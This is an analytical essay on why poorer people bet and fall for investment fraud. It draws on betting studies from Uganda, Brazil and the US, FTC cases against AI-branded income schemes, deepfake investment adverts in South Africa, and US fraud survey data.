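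In further studies by Callan and colleagues, the comparison made those who believed they were worse off feel resentful. It also made them preoccupied with justice, as shown by their results on a version of the Stroop test, the attention test that the sugarcane farmers also took. The idea is that people who feel cheated of what they deserve see gambling as a way to get it.

The experiment changed only what people believed about their position. Nobody became poorer or lost access to a bank, so the motorbike explanation can't easily account for the result. An advertiser could produce the same feeling just as easily, for instance by showing a picture of someone the viewer's age beside a new car.

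Gambling with $20 from a researcher is very different from gambling with rent money, however. Schoen (2022), in *Relative deprivation and its relationship to problem gambling*, notes that the evidence linking deprivation to problem gambling came from laboratories or from surveys taken at a single time. Such surveys can't show whether deprivation or problem gambling came first, and heavy gamblers may feel deprived because they have lost their money. The strength of the link also depends on how serious a person's gambling problem is, according to a meta-analysis, *The relation between personal relative deprivation and the urge to gamble*.

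In *Personal relative deprivation, delay discounting, and gambling*, Callan, Shead and Olson investigated whether a desire for immediate rewards links resentment at being worse off than others to gambling. If it does, resentful people would resemble the Americans in Carvalho and colleagues' payday experiment, who preferred earlier cheques when they were short of cash.

Keshavarz (2020) points out that many people feel deprived and never gamble, and studies hope alongside deprivation as a predictor of risky behaviour. Hope could either reduce or increase risk-taking. Someone who expects a promotion has less need of a jackpot, so realistic hope should protect people. But lottery and investment adverts also offer hope, and a person with no other prospects may be the most willing to believe them.

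### Misjudging the odds

Bettors may also misjudge their chances. Herskowitz cites a study of American horse racing which found that bettors bet too much on long shots more because they misperceived the odds than because they liked large payouts.

Tickets like those in Kampala make misjudging the odds especially costly, because every prediction has to be right. Suppose a ticket covers eight matches and each prediction has a 49 percent chance of being correct. The chance that all eight are correct is about 0.35 percent, so a ticket with a $55 prize is worth $0.19. Now suppose the bettor follows football and believes each prediction has a 55 percent chance. The error is small for one match, but over eight matches it raises the apparent chance of winning to 0.84 percent. The ticket then seems to be worth $0.46, so its $0.35 price looks like a bargain.

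There are signs of such mistakes in Brazil, where online betting has grown quickly. Gabriel Galípolo, the president of Brazil's central bank, told a Senate inquiry about a survey in which betting ranked second among the investments people named. The transcript of the hearing, Senado Federal's *11ª Reunião da CPI das Bets* (2025), also records that the bank had been running a campaign to explain that a bet is not an investment.

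A 2025 study by ANBIMA, a Brazilian association of financial firms, found that many bettors recognised the risks but carried on because betting made sense in their circumstances. Some were trying to increase their income, while others were coping with financial uncertainty or wanted to feel in control of their money. A campaign warning these people that betting is risky would give them no new information. They may still have overestimated their chances, though, because knowing that a bet is risky isn't the same as knowing what it returns.

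### American households after legalisation

The Kampala study shows why people might want to bet, but not what happens to their finances when betting becomes easier. *Gambling Away Stability* (Baker, Balthrop and colleagues, 2025) examined this using bank and credit card records from 230,000 American households. States legalised online sports betting at different times, so Baker and colleagues could compare how households' finances changed after their state legalised it with how they changed over the same period in states that hadn't.

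Households paid for legal bets out of savings, without cutting back on other gambling or spending. For each dollar they bet, they put about one dollar less into investments, which on average would have grown. Households with little financial room suffered most. Their credit card debt rose and they overdrew their bank accounts more often. In the 2026 version of the study, Baker and colleagues instead find the effects concentrated among frequent bettors and households with low savings.

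Fortune reports that household bets rose by $1,100 a year in states that legalised online sports betting, and that net investment fell by nearly 14 percent. The $1,100 is almost certainly an average for households that bet. Fewer than 8 percent of households in the data ever bet, so an average of $1,100 across all households would mean more than $14,000 a year for each one that did.

If bets replace savings rather than other entertainment, people may see betting and saving as two ways to reach the same goal, as the motorbike account suggests. But the American households don't fit that account in other respects. It predicts betting by people who can't save or borrow, but many of these households had investments to cut back and credit cards to borrow on. Baker and colleagues also report that 28 percent of bettors had bought cryptocurrency at some point, compared with 13 percent of other households.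 These bettors seem to be driven more by a taste for risk, or optimism about returns, than by a lack of other options.

The study is better evidence of harm than of persuasion. The records show that betting left some households with smaller investments and others with overdrafts and card debt, which are harder to reverse. But they don't show who saw which advert, and legalisation brought betting apps, convenience and advertising at the same time.

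### Brazil's three billion reais

The best-known figures on betting by the poor come from Brazil's central bank. In September 2024 it estimated that people in families receiving Bolsa Família, the country's main cash benefit for poor families, had sent R$3 billion to betting firms in August. According to Congresso em Foco, a Brazilian news site, the estimate covered 5 million people who had paid through Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. KFGO, an American radio station, reported that the programme then supported 21 million families with an average of R$685 a month, so the R$3 billion was equal to about 20 percent of its monthly budget.

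The R$3 billion in that comparison is the amount families sent to betting companies, not the amount they lost, so it doesn't show that they gambled away a fifth of their benefits. In the Senate hearing, a central bank official compared it to the money people take into a casino. The bank estimated that bettors got back about 85 percent on average as prizes. If families on Bolsa Família got back the same share, they lost about R$450 million, or 3 percent of the month's benefits. Galípolo added that the betting regulator was by then seeing 93 or 94 percent returned, which would reduce the loss to around R$200 million.

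Five million people sent R$3 billion, an average of R$600 each, but KFGO reports a median of R$100. So half of them sent R$100 or less, about a seventh of an average family's benefit, while a minority must have sent far more than R$600. Either some very poor people were betting ruinous sums, or some of the money belonged to other people.

Assis and Menezes (2025), writing in the gambling trade press, report that Wellington Dias, the minister responsible for Bolsa Família, called the betting transactions attributed to recipients "incompatible with reality" and asked the Federal Police to investigate. Evidence then emerged that criminals were using recipients' tax numbers to place bets and launder money, often without the recipients' knowledge. Some recipients were stunned to learn that thousands of reais had supposedly been moved in their names. "God forbid I had that kind of money," one woman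 told the authorities. Dias put the share of recipients who used betting platforms at only 3.4 percent.

Dias had a programme to defend, but the bank's estimate did have weaknesses. In August 2024 many betting firms had no Brazilian company and received money through intermediaries, so the bank had to infer from transfer patterns which payments were bets. It estimated total transfers from all bettors at R$20 billion a month. Since January 2025 licensed firms have had to use identifiable bank accounts, and the bank's newer data show R$20 to 30 billion a month. The newer data support the earlier total, but Dias wasn't disputing that figure. The bank can't tell from payment patterns whether the account holder is the one placing the bets.

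Brazil has since barred recipients from betting, and licensed firms now check tax numbers against a list. *Governo bloqueou acesso a bets de 2,8 milhões de beneficiários do BPC* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026) reports that by July 2026 these checks had blocked 2.8 million of the 27 million people who receive Bolsa Família or BPC, a separate benefit for people on low incomes. *Mais de 3 milhões com benefícios federais são bloqueados em bets* (Rodrigues, 2026) reports that the number had passed 3 million by August.

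So about one recipient in ten had an account with a licensed firm or tried to open one, roughly three times the share that Dias gave. Part of the difference may be because the blocks accumulated over about nine months. The count includes any tax number that a criminal tried to use, but it leaves out unlicensed sites, which by some estimates have as much as 60 percent of the market.

The central bank's figures don't suggest that poor Brazilians were unusually likely to bet, though those who did bet staked a larger share of what they had. People in Bolsa Família families made up roughly a fifth of the about 24 million bettors the bank counted, and sent 15 percent of the money. Assis and Menezes say that a ban covering Bolsa Família and BPC would affect nearly 60 million people, more than a quarter of the population. Many of those are children, so the comparison is rough.

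*Dossiê Brasil Sem Azar*, a document from a campaign against gambling, quotes Brazil's central bank as saying that the commercial appeal of getting rich through betting is more attractive to financially vulnerable people. That may well be true, but payment records can't prove it. Testing it would require knowing which adverts people had seen and how much they would have bet without them. The Senate inquiry's remit included the use of influencers to promote betting.

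Betting can also make borrowing harder. Galípolo told the senators that bettors are a worse credit risk than other people with similar incomes, and that most of the banks he speaks to now charge them more because of it. A courier who bets because he can't get an affordable loan may then find loans even more expensive, which makes betting again more attractive.

### Adverts, warnings and savings

The indivisible-purchase account gives the clearest reason to expect a persuasive message to work better on the poor. An advert can remind people of something they want and can't afford, and offer a way to get it. Someone with savings can simply buy it. The reminder experiment in Kampala found this pattern with a few neutral questions, and a skilled advertiser would presumably have a stronger effect. But the account applies to poor people only if they lack ways to save and borrow, so a poor man with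 a safe place to save and a patient family should be fairly resistant.

If relative deprivation is the cause, the most effective advert would show other people's success, and it would work on anyone who feels left behind. Poor people would respond more only if they felt left behind more often, or if the advert made them feel it more strongly.

On their own, misjudged odds would make poor people bet more than rich people only if poor people made larger mistakes, for example because they have had less schooling. But the same mistake can lead someone in need to bet when a richer person would not. The courier will buy the 10 ticket if he thinks his chance of winning is better than 1 in 15, because the motorbike is worth 150 to him. A colleague with 1,000 in the bank can already afford a motorbike, so the prize is worth only 100 to her, and she will buy the ticket only if she thinks her chance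 is better than 1 in 10.

Suppose the courier and his colleague both think the chance is 1 in 20, and an advert persuades them that it is 1 in 12. The courier buys a ticket and his colleague doesn't. If they both start out believing it is 1 in 12, the courier is already buying tickets, and a similar exaggeration, to 1 in 8, persuades only his colleague to start. So even if need makes poor people more willing to gamble, an experiment could find that a particular advert has a larger effect on the rich, because the poor were buying before they saw it.

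The explanations also imply different remedies. If people misjudge the odds, a warning that states the true return should help, and a savings account should make little difference. If they are trying to raise a lump sum, they may already know the true return, while safe savings or affordable credit would give them a better way to make the same purchase. Neither the warning nor access to savings and credit deals directly with resentment.

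The Kampala experiments favour savings, but the evidence is not conclusive. In the same study, Herskowitz told some of the men how much they had spent on betting and how much they had won, which is a kind of personal warning, but did not compare its effect with that of the box. The budgeting exercise also provided only information. Where it worked, it did so by showing men that they could afford to save, so a message that points to a realistic alternative may succeed where one about risk fails. No such message would be true for men with nothing left after food and rent, who would need credit or a higher income.

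## Income and investment offers that use AI

Unlike a licensed bookmaker, which returns most of what it takes in, a fraudulent investment scheme may return nothing, or a little at the start to encourage larger deposits. Court filings and news reports describe such schemes from the first advert to the loss, and are good evidence of what victims saw and paid. But they rarely include people who scrolled past the advert, so they are poor evidence of who is most susceptible.

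### An online shop run by AI

In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, announced a group of cases called Operation AI Comply. Three of them concerned online shops that supposedly used AI to produce *passive income*, or money earned with little work. Ascend Ecom promised five-figure monthly earnings by the second year and, according to the FTC, defrauded customers of at least $25 million. Ecommerce Empire Builders sold training for almost $2,000 and ready-made shops for up to $35,000.

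The agency sued a similar business, Click Profit, the following March. The FTC's *Plaintiff's Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) describes in unusual detail what happened to its customers. They typically found Click Profit through search results or social media. One Google advert offered up to $150,000 in sales, "guaranteed". It led to a website where visitors could "apply" to invest by answering a few questions, and a salesperson then called them. The cheapest package cost $45,000 and gave the customer 65 percent of any profit. Customers also had to pay for the shop's stock, which was priced at $10,000 in one sales pitch.

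Click Profit said that its AI software found the most profitable products to sell, and that sixteen developers had spent over three years and nearly $5 million building it. This gave buyers a reason to think a beginner's shop could succeed among the millions on Amazon. The FTC alleged that the technology did not exist. The shops mostly sold a seemingly random mix of unbranded goods, such as drying racks, food storage bags and paper clips.

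Click Profit advertised average sales of about $446,500 a year. Amazon's records for 230 Click Profit shops show that the median shop sold about $14,000 worth of goods in total, or $7,200 after Amazon's fees. Even if stock and shipping had been free, a customer with the cheapest package would have kept 65 percent of the $7,200, or $4,680, which is about a tenth of the $45,000 fee. Amazon blocked, suspended or closed around 95 percent of the shops at some point.

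One man who had put his life savings into Click Profit posted honest negative reviews. A lawyer for the company threatened to take everything he and his wife owned, including their home and pensions, and the man agreed to remove the reviews. Threats like this also harm later customers, who find fewer warnings when they search for the company's name.

Click Profit's operators settled with the FTC. The terms included a permanent ban on selling business opportunities and judgments of $13.6 million and $7.3 million, both partly suspended because the defendants could not pay in full. Ascend Ecom's owners settled on similar terms, with a partly suspended judgment of $25 million. So even when the regulator wins, victims can be left without a large share of the money they lost.

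Few people in Ben's position could find $45,000. Click Profit left some customers with heavy credit card debt, so not all paid from savings. But its prices suggest its main market was people with money or good credit.

### A course with AI in its name

Publishing.com sold a cheaper way to earn money from AI, a course called AI Publishing Academy that taught people to publish e-books and audiobooks on Amazon. In a promotional email, the company claimed the course gave people what they needed to make "$1k to $3k a month while only working 1 hour a day". A buyer who believed this could expect to earn back the usual price of $1,995 within two months.

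According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Publishing.com, LLC*, a complaint issued in July 2026, "coaches" encouraged people who had bought the course to add a second programme for $9,800, which included software that drafts books. Many buyers also discovered they had to pay to produce and advertise their books. One reported spending more than $49,000 on advertising, about 25 times the price of the course.

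Publishing.com advertised a 12-month refund with "no questions asked". But after the first three days, buyers could be considered for a refund only if they met conditions in the terms of service. For several months, these included publishing a book of at least 25,000 words or an audiobook at least two hours long. According to the FTC, most buyers never made the advertised income. The company and its founders agreed to pay $1.5 million, enough to refund the course fee to about 750 of its thousands of customers.

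The course had existed since 2019 under names that mentioned audio, and got its AI name in April 2023. FBA Machine, another business in Operation AI Comply, had a similar history. It began as Passive Scaling, and its owner relaunched it in 2023 with "AI-powered" tools after customers sued and demanded refunds. In both cases AI was a new selling point for an old type of offer. It is unclear whether it persuaded more people to pay. Comparing sales before and after the name changes would give some evidence, but public excitement about AI was growing quickly at the same time and could also explain a rise.

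### Deepfake billionaires in South Africa

A *deepfake* is a video, image or recording in which AI makes a real person appear to say or do something they didn't. In South Africa, deepfake adverts featuring Elon Musk and the South African businessman Johann Rupert led people to Banxso, an online trading platform. Daily Investor's *The scheme that used Johann Rupert and Elon Musk* reports that the adverts promised profits of up to R300,000 a month on an investment of R4,700 (less than $300). The adverts used AI to imitate the two men, and the profits would supposedly come from advanced AI too, according to WeeTracker's *Deepfake Scandal & Misconduct Findings Fuel Collapse Of Top SA Trading Firm* (2025).

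*People lured by deepfake ads lose savings* (Mail & Guardian, 2024) reports that Michelle Anderson, a pseudonym, lost her whole pension, most of it overnight. She said the adverts had described the investment as "guaranteed to give you lots of return". Anderson, who cares for a husband with special needs, said the loss had left the family destitute. A survey that measures financial stress by bank balances might have classed her as secure before she saw the advert because she had savings, but someone with full-time caring duties may be unable to earn back a lost lump sum.

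Two pensioners, Zona and Chris Bruyns, lost R1.71 million (nearly $100,000) investing with Banxso. In the Mail & Guardian's *Banxso investors lose life savings* (2024), they and other investors allege that the company's consultants contacted them after they clicked on deepfake adverts. The adverts gave a minimum investment of R4,800, and the couple lost more than 350 times that amount. Banxso offered to repay less than half of their loss, in instalments over five months.

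Another pensioner, whom reporters call Norman, may have lost R1 million, according to GroundUp's *Pensioner loses everything on Banxso*. The Daily Maverick (2024) reports that he was offered a settlement of tens of thousands of US dollars and told to log in and withdraw it. By then South Africa's financial regulator had suspended Banxso's licence and frozen its accounts. A freeze can preserve money for all the victims but delay repayment to anyone who needs it now.

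The regulator eventually fined Banxso R2 billion (about $118 million) and banned some of its executives from the industry for 30 years. It found that the company had misappropriated clients' funds and given clients false or misleading information. Banxso disputed the decision. The company has repeatedly denied any involvement in the deepfakes, according to the Mail & Guardian. Its chief operating officer blamed hackers, according to Daily Investor's *Woman who lost R458,000 with Banxso shares nightmare story*.

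The Cape Argus (2025) argued that the regulator had made Banxso a scapegoat for an industry-wide problem. It pointed to the regulator's June 2025 warning about adverts that promised R13,000 to R17,000 a day on R4,500. This suggests that closing one platform won't stop the adverts, though a problem across the industry would not excuse the misuse of clients' money.

### From the first advert to larger payments

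The hardship in these adverts is usually a job the viewer can't afford to leave, rather than hunger or unpaid rent. Publishing.com spoke of "leaving your 9 to 5 job forever". On Click Profit's website, a supposed customer expected to replace his wife's income within two years so that she could retire. These offers may appeal to a tired employee with savings at least as much as to Ben.

The adverts then introduce someone who has already succeeded. Click Profit said that "everyday people" could make a lot of money, and Publishing.com showed more than 200 video testimonials, some from its own employees. An ordinary person's success makes the income look attainable. It may also make viewers feel that they have fallen behind, a feeling that made people more willing to gamble in Callan and colleagues' experiment. Deepfakes of Musk or Rupert instead lend the offer the authority of someone known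 for making money.

The first payment in many investment schemes is fairly small, which limits what viewers think they are risking. A doubtful person may see it as a cheap way to test the scheme. But the same amount may be a lot for some households. Africa Check examined a deepfake television interview that promoted an investment platform in Kenya, and described the required initial payment of KSh32,000 as substantial.

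The test then seems to succeed. A man called David, who joined a Nigerian Ponzi scheme (one that pays earlier investors with money from later ones), told the Pulitzer Center that profits appeared in his online wallet within 15 to 20 minutes. "You just click, wait, and see the money appear," he said. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which analyses complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes the same step in cryptocurrency fraud, where fake trading platforms show victims fake profits.

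False account balances make investment fraud harder to learn from than betting. A man in Kampala who loses his stake knows that he has lost. A cautious investor who starts with a small sum and watches what happens is behaving sensibly, but the false balance leads him to believe that the scheme works. He can test it only by trying to withdraw his money, and even that can mislead him if the fraudsters pay out a small amount to win his trust.

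Victims then make larger payments. AARP's *Criminals Are Using Elon Musk's Image to Promote Bogus Investments, Fake Products* describes an American who invested more than $300,000 of his and his wife's retirement savings. When he tried to get the money back, the fraudster demanded fees he couldn't afford. Such a fee can seem worth paying even to someone who is suspicious. Suppose an account shows $20,000 and the fee to withdraw it is $1,000. Anyone who thinks the balance has more than a 1 in 20 chance of being real will expect to gain by paying. Refusing also means accepting that the whole sum is probably gone.

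A poor victim has less money to lose than a rich one, but if he borrows, he can lose more than he owns and be left in debt. The OECD's *Deepfake Scam Uses AI to Defraud Man of £76,000* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents, collects news reports about a man from Brighton, England, who borrowed much of what he lost. The FBI notes that cryptocurrency fraudsters also offer victims loans so that they can invest more.

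### A prize letter that many people recognised as a scam

The cases can't show how many people would have ignored the offer. In *Call to Claim your Prize*, Wood, Liu and colleagues studied an earlier step, the decision to reply. They wrote a letter telling people they had won a large cash prize and should call a number to "activate" it. They modelled the letter on 25 real solicitations that had deceived victims around Los Angeles. The researchers expected 5 to 10 percent of people to be willing to call. Among 211 American adults recruited online, 48.82 percent were at least somewhat likely to call.

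Wood and colleagues randomly varied two features that are common in real scams. Some letters named well-known shops such as Target and Walmart, while others mentioned only a "vendor". Some gave a deadline, and others asked people to claim the prize as soon as possible. Neither feature made a clear difference overall. People were more willing to call if they thought replying had larger benefits and smaller risks. Their ratings of benefits and risks explained 45 percent of the variation in willingness beyond what the other variables in the analysis explained.

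This relationship is strong but may be partly circular. Participants rated the risks and benefits just after saying how likely they were to call, so some may have chosen ratings that justified their answer.

More educated people were less willing to call in response to the prize letter, though education explained only about 3 percent of the variation. Wood and colleagues found that neither income nor financial status predicted willingness to call. They repeated the study with 291 people and again found a link with education but not with income. If income mattered as much as education, at least one of the two experiments would probably have detected it. This is some evidence that poorer people are no more likely to respond to a prize letter, although the experiments measured only what people said they would do. The researchers did not test whether the letter was more persuasive to people with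 an urgent bill.

In the second experiment, some participants had to pay a fee of $5 or $100 to claim the $50,000 prize. Across all groups, 25.7 percent were at least somewhat likely to respond. The fee made people less willing to respond, but the $100 fee had hardly more effect than the $5 fee. If people were weighing the cost against the prize, the larger fee should have put off many more of them. Perhaps they took any fee as a warning sign. That habit would be useful against prize scams, but it doesn't help with investment offers, because everyone expects to pay something first when they invest.

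About 60 percent of participants in each experiment mentioned that the letter might be a scam. Some people who suspected fraud may still have thought a phone call cost nothing. Warning them that the letter could be a scam would add little, but explaining what happens after the call might help. Wood and colleagues point out that fraudsters put people who reply on a list and sell it to others, so even a free call can expose a person to more fraud later.

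### Why the FBI's totals can't settle the question

The FBI reported that in 2025 it received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. Investment fraud accounted for about a fifth of these complaints but 71 percent of the losses.

| Complaints to the FBI in 2025 | Number | Total lost | Average lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | $20,700 |
| All types, mentioning AI | 22,364 | $893 million | $39,900 |
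| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.6 billion | $118,500 |
| Investment fraud, mentioning AI | 4,356 | $632 million | $145,100 |

The average loss in investment complaints that mention AI is 22 percent higher than in investment complaints generally, but this doesn't show that AI makes people pay more. Fraudsters may use AI more on wealthy targets, or victims with large losses may investigate more thoroughly and so be more likely to discover its use. A few very large losses can also raise an average sharply.

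The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if it mentions AI, whether AI was used to sell the investment or was what was being sold. This leaves out anyone who didn't realise that AI was involved. The bureau infers that there are many such victims because AI-related complaints account for so little of the money lost to investment fraud. But some of the remaining losses must have come from frauds that didn't use AI.

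The report breaks complaints down by age and state but not by income or savings. In cryptocurrency investment fraud, people in their twenties lost about $25,000 on average, and people aged 60 or over lost about $202,000. Much of this gap may reflect wealth, since older people have had more time to save, and they may also receive different offers. The difference in average losses is therefore not a reliable measure of how much easier older people are to persuade.

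Underreporting also distorts the FBI's figures. CyberScoop points out that they rely entirely on what people submit, and that nobody knows how many victims stay silent. Wood and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of mass-marketing fraud victims tell the authorities. The distortion matters most if poorer victims are less likely to report, for instance because they lost less money or don't expect to get it back.

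Suppose 1,000 poor people and 1,000 rich people see the same advert. Fifty of the poor lose $400 each, and one in ten of them complains. Twenty of the rich lose $50,000 each, and half of them complain. The authorities receive five complaints from poor people about $2,000 in total, and ten from rich people about $500,000. The rich appear to be the main victims, although the poor were two and a half times as likely to lose money. With other reporting rates, complaints could instead overstate the poor's share of victims. A survey that asks people about all their losses, including those they didn't report, avoids part of this problem.

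### Who sees the adverts

Poor people may also see more of these offers. Advertising platforms generally try to show adverts to people likely to respond. If people with money trouble click more often on offers of quick income, the software could learn to show them more, even if nobody at the platform or the scheme chose to target them.

Each new version of an advert that people see raises the chance that they will pay at least once. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a 4 percent chance of paying every time they see a new version. If Ann sees two versions and Ben sees six, the chance of paying at least once is about 8 percent for Ann and 22 percent for Ben.

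The documented cases are only thin evidence that this happens. Which?'s *How crypto investment scammers peddle celebrity deepfakes online with ease* describes Karen, a 61-year-old former police officer from Belfast, who noticed a deepfake advert for investment bonds on Facebook and saw another for the same bonds later that day. She lost £2,350. The platform may have shown her the second advert because she showed interest in the first, or the fraudsters may have been showing both to much of the population. We can't tell from her case whether someone poorer or richer would have seen them as often.

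There is better evidence that fraudsters adapt adverts to countries. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024) found that adverts for a scheme called Quantum AI used doctored footage from broadcasters across Europe. Adverts in Britain presented the scheme as a government initiative, while those in the European Union featured Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. DUBAWA's *Meta's ad failures fuel AI-powered investment scams in Ghana* describes a paid Facebook advert that used a deepfake video, promised GH¢11,200 within 24 hours and linked to a copy of a popular Ghanaian news site. Choosing a country and a familiar face is a crude form of personalisation that doesn't require any knowledge of a viewer's finances.

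Researchers could test whether financial trouble affects which adverts people are shown by placing two harmless adverts with the same budget and target audience, one about earning extra money and one unrelated to money. They would then compare how often each reached poorer neighbourhoods. If the first reached them more often, the advert's content would be affecting who saw it. The comparison would miss differences between neighbours, such as whether one had just searched for a loan. Platforms could study those differences better because they record who saw each advert and what that person had clicked on before.

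## Who loses money to fraud: a United States survey

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, surveys households every year, and since 2024 it has asked a cross-section of adults about fraud as well as their finances. This makes the survey more useful here than the FBI's complaint totals, which can't show how fraud losses vary with income or savings. In *How Do Consumers' Fraud Experiences Vary with Their Financial Vulnerability?*, Routh and Toh (2025), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, used the 2024 answers to compare people by how large a financial shock they could absorb.

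Routh and Toh called people "financially vulnerable" if they could not cover a $400 emergency expense with cash, money in the bank or a credit card they would pay off at the next statement. This group made up 29 percent of consumers. Another 20 percent were "somewhat financially resilient", meaning they could pay the $400 but could not cover three months' expenses if they lost their income. The remaining 51 percent could do both and were "financially resilient". Ben, who has no savings, would be financially vulnerable, while Ann, whose $6,000 would last three months, would be financially resilient.

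The pattern by income is weaker. The Federal Reserve's own report on the same survey, *Banking and Credit*, found that fraud was about equally common at all income levels. (It dates the incidents to 2024, while Routh and Toh date them to 2023.) One reason is that richer people own more credit cards and so experience more card fraud. Card companies usually refund this fraud in full, so the survey asks about losses only for other kinds, such as fraud involving debit cards, bank transfers or cryptocurrency.

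### From incident to lasting loss

Among vulnerable consumers, 11 percent experienced fraud that did not involve credit cards, about 1.6 times the 7 percent rate among resilient consumers. Vulnerable consumers were nearly three times as likely to lose money that they did not fully recover (4.6 percent of all vulnerable consumers, compared with 1.6 percent of all resilient consumers).

About 42 percent of vulnerable victims ended up out of pocket, compared with 23 percent of resilient ones, a ratio of about 1.8. These percentages come from dividing the second pair of figures by the first. Multiplying this ratio by the 1.6 ratio for how often fraud occurs gives the whole gap of about 2.9, so what happens once a fraud is under way contributes at least as much to the gap as how often fraud occurs.

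Routh and Toh's figures for different types of fraud show where victims' fortunes diverge:

| Share of victims | Vulnerable | Resilient |
|---|---|---|
| Bank-account fraud: lost money at first | 77.8% | 63.0% |
| Bank-account fraud: never fully recovered it | 39.2% | 20.0% |
| Other fraud outside credit cards: lost money at first | 53.9% | 44.5% |
| Other fraud outside credit cards: never fully recovered it | 40.5% | 24.1% |

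In bank-account fraud, half of the vulnerable victims who lost money did not get all of it back, compared with about a third of the resilient ones. Around 22 percent of vulnerable victims spent 40 hours or more trying to recover money, twice the share of resilient victims, and around 40 percent spent at least 10 hours, compared with 25 percent. Part of this difference may arise because more vulnerable victims had lost money in the first place. The loss chain does not count time spent on recovery, though 40 hours would be worth $600 at $15 an hour.

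These percentages are shares of people. The Federal Reserve's *Banking* (2026), which covers the following year's survey, gives the dollar amounts lost. Among people who lost money, the median loss before any recovery was $400 for those with incomes below $50,000 and $600 for those with incomes of $100,000 or more. One in ten losses was at least $4,750 in the lower-income group and at least $11,500 in the higher-income group. Higher-income people may therefore lose more money overall. But the median loss in the lower-income group equals the emergency expense used to define a vulnerable consumer, and 61 percent of the lower-income group could not have covered a $500 expense from savings.

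### Persuasion, theft and reverse causation

The survey is good evidence that fraud harms some groups more than others, but weak evidence of susceptibility, because it doesn't separate persuasion from theft. In the questionnaire in the Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026), respondents report whether they experienced a "fraud or scam", but not who made the payment. Ben would give the same answer whether a thief had copied his debit card or he had paid for the fake trading program himself.

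Routh and Toh suggest that vulnerable people may recover less of the money they lose to fraud because more of their losses come from deception. American banks must often refund a payment that the customer did not authorise, and federal rules limit the customer's liability to $50 if he reports an electronic theft within two days. Banks usually don't have to refund a payment that the customer was deceived into making. Routh and Toh also suggest that vulnerable people may know less about getting refunds, or that banks may treat customers with small balances less favourably.

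The payment method could also affect how much victims recover. In the 2025 survey, 65 percent of victims of fraud involving cryptocurrency had losses they did not fully recover, compared with 31 percent of victims of fraud involving a debit card. If vulnerable victims more often paid by methods that are hard to reverse, they would recover less even if they were no easier to deceive.

*Confident you can detect financial fraud?* (Fontes, Valdes and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,004 American adults. Among those with incomes below $50,000, 19 percent had lost money to fraud in the past year, compared with 10 percent of those with $100,000 or more. Lower-income people were less likely to report receiving suspicious messages, but this does not rule out greater exposure as the explanation for their higher rate of loss. The survey asked about messages that people *suspected* were fraudulent,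 so someone who received many and recognised none would answer no.

The survey records people's finances after the incident, so fraud may have made some of them vulnerable. Of every 1,000 consumers, 287 were vulnerable, and about 13 of these had unrecovered losses. Another 512 were resilient, and about 8 of these did. If 6 of the 13 had been resilient until fraud made them vulnerable, then grouping people by their finances before the fraud would give both groups about the same rate of loss.

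A resilient person starts with enough savings for three months, and only a quarter of unrecovered losses were $2,500 or more, so fraud probably pushed few people out of the resilient group. But a loss of $500 could easily push someone from the middle group into the vulnerable one. Reverse causation might therefore explain much of the gap, though probably not all. A survey that recorded people's savings before the fraud could show how much.

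Routh and Toh also mention mental load as a possible reason why vulnerable people might miss the signs of a scam, citing the study of sugarcane farmers, but they say the data can't establish the causes. Later research on scarcity suggests that mental load explains little of the gap.

### When richer people say yes more often

People with higher incomes had lost money to fraud less often, but Fontes and colleagues found that they were more willing to accept an offer with obvious signs of fraud. They asked people whether they would invest in something with "a guaranteed, risk-free 25% annual return every year for the next 5 years", which would triple their money. Overall, 63 percent said they definitely or probably would, including 74 percent of people with incomes above $100,000 and 58 percent of those with incomes below $50,000.

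Fontes and colleagues treat a yes as a failure to detect the fraud, but the question is a poor test of detection. Anyone who takes the question literally should say yes, because a guaranteed 25 percent return would be an excellent investment. A person with no money to invest may say no without noticing anything wrong.

A survey of 2,861 people with investments outside retirement accounts supports this second point. The FINRA Foundation, the educational arm of the body that regulates American brokerage firms, asked them about the same offer, and half said they would invest. Investors earning under $50,000 and those earning $100,000 or more differed by only four percentage points, so much of the 16-point gap in the general population may reflect who has money to invest.

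The investors most at risk are not necessarily the richest. According to the FINRA Foundation's *Finfluencer Followers and Social Media Scrollers* (2026), investors who take guidance from social media tend to be younger and male, with smaller portfolios. InvestmentNews (2026) reports that they are significantly more likely than other investors to be victims of investment fraud. Earlier research found that victims of investment fraud were of higher status than the general population, but this may partly reflect the higher status of investors as a whole.

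### Different scams, different victims

Comparing people whom scammers have already approached removes some of the differences in exposure. DeLiema, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Does One Size Fit All?*, did this with 1,375 people who had reported scams to the Better Business Bureau, apparently in the same survey that found little or no effect of education overall. Dividing the scams by type gives a less uniform picture:

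| Type of scam | Example | Links with money and education |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | Fake investment, prize or job | Higher earners, people who had attended college and financially fragile people were more likely to lose money |
| Threat | Bogus tax demand | Financially fragile people were less likely to respond |
| Purchase | A pet that doesn't exist | None reported |
| Phishing | Email posing as a bank | People who had attended college were less likely to respond |

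"Financially fragile" here means unable to find $2,000 within 30 days. Both high income and fragility were associated with losses in opportunity scams, the type closest to aspiration-targeted persuasion. The two can occur together, since someone can earn a good salary and have no savings. Income may give people access to money or credit to hand over, and fragility may give them a reason to want more. DeLiema and colleagues recommend directing warnings about these scams at people who are financially insecure or in debt, whatever their income.

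Fewer than 400 of the reports concerned opportunity scams, and people who report scams to a consumer organisation may differ from those who don't. Reverse causation could again explain some of the link with fragility, but it is less likely to explain the link with college, since a scam can't change whether someone went.

Lonely people were more likely to respond to opportunity scams, but loneliness was not linked to losing money in them. People who decided not to discuss the offer with anyone were more likely to lose money. People who had already heard of the particular scam were less likely to lose money, and this knowledge reduced vulnerability by up to 86 percent, depending on the type of scam. Higher financial literacy was associated with fewer losses in opportunity scams, although attending college was associated with more.

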